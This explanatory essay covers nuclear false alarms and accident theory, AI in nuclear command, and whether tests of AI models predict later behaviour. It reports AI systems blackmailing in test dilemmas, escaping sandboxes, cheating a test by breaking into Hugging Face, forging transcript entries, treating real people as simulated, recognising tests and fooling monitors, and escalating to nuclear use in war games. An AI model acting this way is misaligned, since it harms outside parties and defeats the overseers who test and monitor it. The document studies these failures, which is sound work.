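On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm an attack.

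*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the government's auditors at GAO, found that simulated data from a test had entered the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulated data had reached the live display by a route NORAD could never reproduce.

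At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, although NORAD said by phone that it had no sign of an attack. The display went blank, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. Soon the Pentagon's command post also received warnings.

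The fault was in the messages between the posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a dummy attack warning that gave the number of missiles as zero. A 46-cent chip had failed and was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Officers at every post realised within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not match any plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

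The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong.

One of these alarms woke Brzezinski at about three in the morning, though sources disagree about which. In Robert Gates's memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive, an aide reported 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

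Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war, because people had recognized the machines' errors. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions fit the facts, since nobody prepared a launch order but crews started the engines of nuclear bombers because of a broken chip.

### September 1983

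On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet satellite centre reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. Operators who checked the satellites' pictures directly saw no launch. He thought a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier and was known to give false alarms. Investigators later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

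Podvig thinks the usual story exaggerates the danger. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and the officers who received it would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's report. Even if they had believed it, the most serious likely result would have been a preliminary command. In his account, the Soviet decision to wait for explosions did more to prevent disaster than Petrov's judgement.

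Distrust also helped contain a failure in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices add parts, and therefore more ways for faults to combine. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

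Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They credited these records to leaders who put safety first, backup staff and equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. On this view, a good enough organisation can make even a hazardous system very reliable.

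The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the optimists. Sagan searched the records for near misses and for how the military responded to them. He judged that Perrow's theory explained more of what he found, although he had expected the optimists' theory to do better.

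Sagan gives an example of a safeguard that created a new danger. Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the base fell silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had exploded, the accident could have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack.

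Sagan also doubted that the military learned well from its mistakes. Officials tended to blame a cheap chip or one person's error and leave the system's design alone. They did learn something from the false alarm of November 1979, since no fighters took off during the one on 3 June 1980. But to find the faulty chip, NORAD then ran the live system exactly as it had been on 3 June. The fault returned on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. A test on live computers had also caused the November alarm. A separate $16 million test centre began work that September.

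It is hard to refute either theory with this record. In each near miss, something went wrong, as Perrow would expect, and someone caught it, as the Berkeley group would expect. Sagan argued that the alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. This is plausible, since the officers who dismissed the alarms did so partly because no war seemed imminent.

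The lack of any accidental nuclear war is weak evidence about the yearly risk, because it is quite compatible with risks that differ by a factor of ten. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk had been 1% in each of the 77 years since, the chance of getting through all of them without such a war would be 0.99^77, or about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 93%.

### What AI could change without controlling a launch

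The American military is modernising its nuclear command systems. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), its warning systems are already partly automated, and AI could improve how they process, check and present information. For example, a program that compared every command post's data in June 1980 might have found the contradiction in seconds. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) also describes both opportunities and risks from using AI in the nuclear chain of command.

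However, developers would have almost no real attacks on which to train a warning model. They would have to use simulations, tests and peacetime launches, so a real attack or an unusual false alarm could differ greatly from the training data.

AI could also advise commanders. Shanahan (2026), a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that such influence may be more dangerous than direct control of weapons. He worries about AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. Much of this AI may sit outside the nuclear system, in the intelligence and planning software of conventional forces. A president who was free to decide could still make a bad decision if several of these tools had described a routine troop movement as preparation for war.

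AI could also make false alarms more dangerous by weakening a country's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. The Soviet military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought those could still destroy 80 American targets, so it could wait before responding to a warning. If AI helped an enemy find mobile launchers, or if a government merely feared that it could, waiting would look riskier.

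A government might respond by automating retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments, summarised in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), found that automated threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. But if leaders cannot withdraw a threat, they also cannot correct it after a false alarm. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a retaliation system that would work automatically during a crisis, after a warning to the enemy. Podvig writes that the leadership did not support the idea enough to adopt it, and that the system never operated in that mode.

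### Language models in nuclear war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had a language model run eight simulated countries, choosing their diplomatic and military actions over two simulated weeks. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was worded.

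Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of the 21 games, which totaled 329 turns, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the rival could not tell that the change was accidental.

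| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly.

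Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 often made threats without acting on them, and predicted a conventional attack. Testing only without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look like the most cautious of the three models, but real nuclear warnings leave only minutes to respond.

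These results are weak evidence about what AI would do in a real crisis. There were only 21 games, and developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. No people played the same games for comparison. The models also acted as heads of state, whereas a real system would more likely advise one, and a model trying to win a game may behave differently from one asked for careful advice. The experiments do show that a model that is restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another.

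### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. A defence act signed in December 2024 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

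The difference in wording matters because a promise about the decision alone would have covered none of the faults of 1979, 1980 or 1983, which all arose earlier in the chain. The word "informing" covers those earlier steps, but a person can be in the loop without the time or information to disagree.

By late 2026 governments had not turned these statements into formal commitments not to let AI make launch decisions, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Older arms control was also failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House still thinks agreement may be easier on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions. It expects armed forces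 to adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement would stay useful for years.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its nuclear weapons systems for ways they could fail, taking AI into account, because AI is entering these systems before the safeguards are ready.

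### Can people still catch the error?

In 1980 the officers could see the sensor data directly, without relying on the faulty equipment, and the false numbers were obviously inconsistent. An AI system that combined every source into one clear assessment could remove both clues. If the same model interpreted the satellite and radar data, a flaw in it could also make both sources falsely indicate a missile, creating a common-mode failure across two otherwise independent sensors.

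People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which is called automation bias. Soviet operators caught errors partly because they knew their equipment was bad. Suppose a warning system produces 100 serious false alarms over some long period, and officers catch 99.9% of them. On average, 0.1 get through. Now suppose AI eliminates 99 of the 100. The remaining one is an error that a very good system failed to filter out, and the officers have almost no experience of false alarms. If they have only an 80% chance of catching it, an average of 0.2 get through, twice as many as before. In this invented example, the AI makes people safer only if the officers' chance of catching the remaining alarm stays above 90%.

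After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Under an equivalent rule for AI, officers would receive the original sensor data by a separate route and train on cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Comparing sources takes time. An AI that finished its analysis in seconds could leave people more time for it, unless commanders demanded a faster decision instead.

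## Do weaker or closely watched systems predict later ones?

AI developers can study only the systems they already have, mostly in tests and under supervision, and they have to infer how a more capable system will behave in the world. Officers who watch for missiles similarly train on simulations and false alarms because they have almost no real attacks to learn from. Supporters of staged release think the developers' inference is usually good enough to act on, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail in the one case where nobody can try again.

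The inference has to cross three gaps:

- from a weaker model to a stronger one
- from a test to real use
- from a system that people are watching to one that believes they aren't

### From a weaker model to a stronger one

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in invented ethical dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

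The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the assistant always did the right thing. This reduced misbehaviour across three dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. This worked as well as their best test-like training, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better in a broad audit of other misbehaviour, where training on near-copies of the tests had brought no improvement.

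A developer who trains on near-copies of a test can therefore lose a warning sign without removing the danger. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. De Havilland had a similar problem with the Comet airliner, because it ran the fatigue test on a fuselage that an earlier strength test had toughened.

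These experiments show good behaviour carrying over between situations within one model, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when the model changes. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence about larger ones, although Anthropic had seen improvements in each model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. They also don't fully understand why their best methods work, which makes it harder to predict where those methods will fail.

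A method that works on one model may work differently on the next. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Fixing one fault can also leave others. After making progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic published new cases of models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling transcripts.

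Claude Mythos 5 was the biggest surprise among Anthropic's own models. After its models broke into several real systems, Anthropic gave eight of them two simulated tasks that they could not complete within the rules. In one, a cybersecurity exercise, researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the other, a programming task, they counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

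| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted escape in the programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who had seen only the first four rows might have predicted a harm rate of 20% to 40% for Mythos 5, less than half the true figure. The same prediction would have been right for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and too high for Sonnet 5. Misbehaviour did not simply rise with ability, since Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models but had less than half the harm rate of Mythos 5. The rates are poor forecasts for ordinary use because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

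Anthropic has a partial explanation for Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one of them with exercises that rewarded stopping when a task was impossible. The company worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its tests at the time could not measure how much the choice mattered.

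Developers rely on each new model resembling the last. SOFX, a news outlet, reports that much of Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4.6 came from its continuity with earlier models, which people had used widely without signs of intentional misbehaviour. Jetliner makers reason in much the same way, but they have far more complete service records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover this until August or later. The company attributes the break-in to recklessness in pursuing a task, not deliberate sabotage.

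### From a test to real use

The most serious known incident of this kind began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

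The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answers they needed. They kept going because they thought the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

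OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
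| 5 July | A second alert revealed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

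OpenAI's decisive alert did not come until eight days after the break-in started, and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board. By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The damage was survivable, since Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

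The incident is in one respect a misleading guide to ordinary products, because OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure what the models could do. The company later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But during the incident the agents acted on real computers that belonged to another company, which in effect turned the test into a deployment.

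Researchers had seen this type of misbehaviour before, though not on this scale. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the work, or to appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure how a model tends to behave. The break-in fits both the pattern METR described and its doubts about benchmarks.

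METR's later investigation was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents often made mistakes. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, because the agents under investigation had found a way to disguise some of the commands they ran. The false entries the researchers found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people. The researchers might have missed more sophisticated forgeries.

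Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents, from January. A wider search of 481 million found nothing else as severe.

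The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, as was normal in its security tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model exceeded its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that were milder but closer to everyday work. Claude submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone, bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or permission, and ran commands on an insecure server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*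 that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

That should prevent similar accidents, but it may make the tests less like real use. If a model never reaches a real website during testing, developers get no direct evidence of how it treats one.

### From a watched system to an unwatched one

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, seemingly a perfect result, but it had recognised that they were tests. It had also been trained on near-copies of one of them, the blackmail test, which is another reason to distrust the low scores.

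Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real, and never in those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

The rate in real use is 10%, twenty times the rate measured in tests. If researchers then make the tests more realistic, so that the model recognises only half of them, the measured rate rises to 5%. The model would look ten times worse without having changed, so a worse score can result from more realistic testing.

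Anthropic's 2026 incidents involved the opposite effect. In the simulated security exercise, whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had described at least part of its surroundings as fake. In 76% of these runs, it treated everything as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The exercise was in fact simulated, but Mythos 5 had repeatedly given the same justification during the real break-in, when it was false.

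In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but it generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task. It also found that the model acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

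Researchers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic has released Petri 2.0, a more realistic version of a tool in which one AI system invents a situation for another and plays the people in it. But in the September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that the simulated people's messages may still reveal the test because they sound as if a language model wrote them. Anthropic's newest models also took severely harmful actions only when they described the setting as simulated, so the tests could not show what those models would do in a setting they accepted as real.

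Starting a new model from a point in the record of a real incident avoids some of this artificiality. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, but almost always went ahead from a similar point in the record of an internal research model. The method is imperfect because the new model inherits another model's actions, and Opus 5 took only one step in these trials.

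Interpretability could in principle show whether a model's stated reasons match its internal processing. For Mythos 5, it gave only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its internal confidence.

Developers can also monitor real use more closely, so that they depend less on tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on those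 evaluations at the time, and OpenAI has since improved them using lessons from the incident.

Monitors can be fooled too. One that Anthropic used to review transcripts afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. With another model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore help or mislead a monitor, depending on the model.

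### What results should change people's minds?

Supporters of learning by iteration can point out that people survived all these failures and learned from them. OpenAI's agents persisted in the same way as the long-running model it had paused earlier, and companies could still shut them down. Researchers are also beginning to identify causes. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. If cheating in training is a main cause, developers can reduce it by fixing the tasks.

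Critics can point out that Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. OpenAI saw early signs and let the work continue. Noticing failures was the weakest part of the process even though most of these agents did little to hide from people, which gives little reason for confidence that companies would notice failures in systems that might try to hide.

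Predictions made in advance would be better evidence than explanations afterwards. Before releasing a new model, a developer could publish how often it expected the model to misbehave in specified situations and which severe failures it thought possible. It should make these predictions from earlier models alone, before seeing the new model's results. An outside group would then score them against both tests and records of real use. The table of Anthropic's models can't provide this kind of evidence, because the company designed those tests after the incidents.

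Suppose supporters of iteration expect a 5% chance that each new model will produce a severe failure nobody had listed in advance, and critics expect a 50% chance. Supporters would then give five releases in a row without such a failure a probability of 0.95^5, or about 77%, and critics would give it 0.5^5, or about 3%. That record would favour the supporters by about 25 to 1, while a single release with such a failure would favour the critics by 10 to 1. This evidence would be weaker if the releases were very similar or if the monitoring could easily miss a failure.

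A scorer would need far more access than outsiders usually get. According to The Decoder, METR thinks finding the root causes of an incident requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. It also wants experiments that remove parts of that data to see what changes. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and employees.

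Supporters of iteration should become less confident if severe surprises continue after developers have installed better monitoring, or if models score well before release and then misbehave in use. Critics should become less pessimistic if predictions hold across a large jump in ability, including in situations that the models don't recognise as tests. Yudkowsky could still object that the predictions had only been checked on models that people could stop. Successful predictions would not refute that objection, but they would make it less plausible that behaviour will change abruptly when people can no longer stop a model.

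## How much can testing show about rare disasters?

Scoring predictions over a few model releases can reveal failures that happen fairly often. For disasters that must almost never happen, testers usually have only a record of trials in which nothing went wrong. How much that record can show depends mainly on its length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence that p is low. To find the highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record, we solve

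(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.3%. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the chance that this particular system is safe. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of tests this long would finish without a failure.

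The rule works for hours as well as trials. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. (The requirement they cite exempted software faults, and they thought this exemption was unreasonable.) To show that a system meets the target, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

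### Why testing alone cannot certify life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail about once every ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

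Testing can take far too long even if engineers fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

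Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command and control system and found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

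Redundancy doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed to show that a disaster is rare. Suppose three teams separately write the same program, and a computer takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But the teams might make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Engineers could measure how often reliable versions fail together, but shared failures are also rare, so measuring them would take just as much testing.

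Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept much lower reliability targets or stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment. They found an exception for slow systems. If a system received one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, engineers could wait as little as 16 days on average to see a failure at the target rate. But the test would need about 14 million realistic inputs, which nobody could supply for a system such as missile warning.

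Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should expect after a clean test if they have no other evidence. In their model of complete ignorance, after T hours without failure, the chance of going another t hours without failure is

T/(T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. This formula is consistent with the rule of three. The rule gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, while the formula averages over all the rates that fit the result.

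### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini accept evidence other than testing if it has a scientific basis, but they doubt it can make up for the limits of testing. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The engineer would essentially have to believe the claim before starting, because the test would add almost no support for it.

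A developer's record is one source of confidence. If the same methods have met the target on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that they will do so again is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Ten successes out of ten give the next system about a 92% chance of meeting its target, which leaves an 8% chance of missing it. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Engineers can legitimately combine a good record with a long test without failures, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination is not dramatically stronger evidence than the test alone.

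In physical engineering, a safety margin adds a lot of confidence. If a beam holds twice its intended load, it will almost certainly hold the intended load. Software usually has no equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. A design that differs only slightly from a trusted one can also justify some confidence, as with airliners. Proofs can rule out whole classes of fault, but only in a formal description of the product.

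Very reliable software exists. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this came from running many copies for years, so it wasn't available when the switches were new. Safety standards have not solved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding class, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

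### Driverless cars

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. This figure comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the death rate on American roads, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

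By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

The two distances are similar only by coincidence. RAND's figure concerns deaths and assumes there are none. Injury crashes are much more common, so they allow a precise comparison much sooner. Waymo's 82% reduction is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of 1,026. For serious injuries, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the figure for human drivers is exact. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270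 million miles, so that distance is barely enough to show anything about deaths alone.

The roads differ too. RAND's rate covers the whole country, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results provide little evidence about rural roads.

An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But a system with a good average can still do worse in some places. In Austin, one of the four cities in the study, Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo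 Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in most of the places where they operate. But the evidence comes from public roads, so Waymo could not have collected it before the cars went into service. Society could risk collecting it this way because it can survive car crashes, whereas it would not survive a failed critical try with transformative AI.

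### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Language models go through trials much faster than cars. People send them billions of queries a day, while a safety test typically contains hundreds or thousands. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or a million bad answers in every billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct testing is too coarse to measure severe behaviour this rare.

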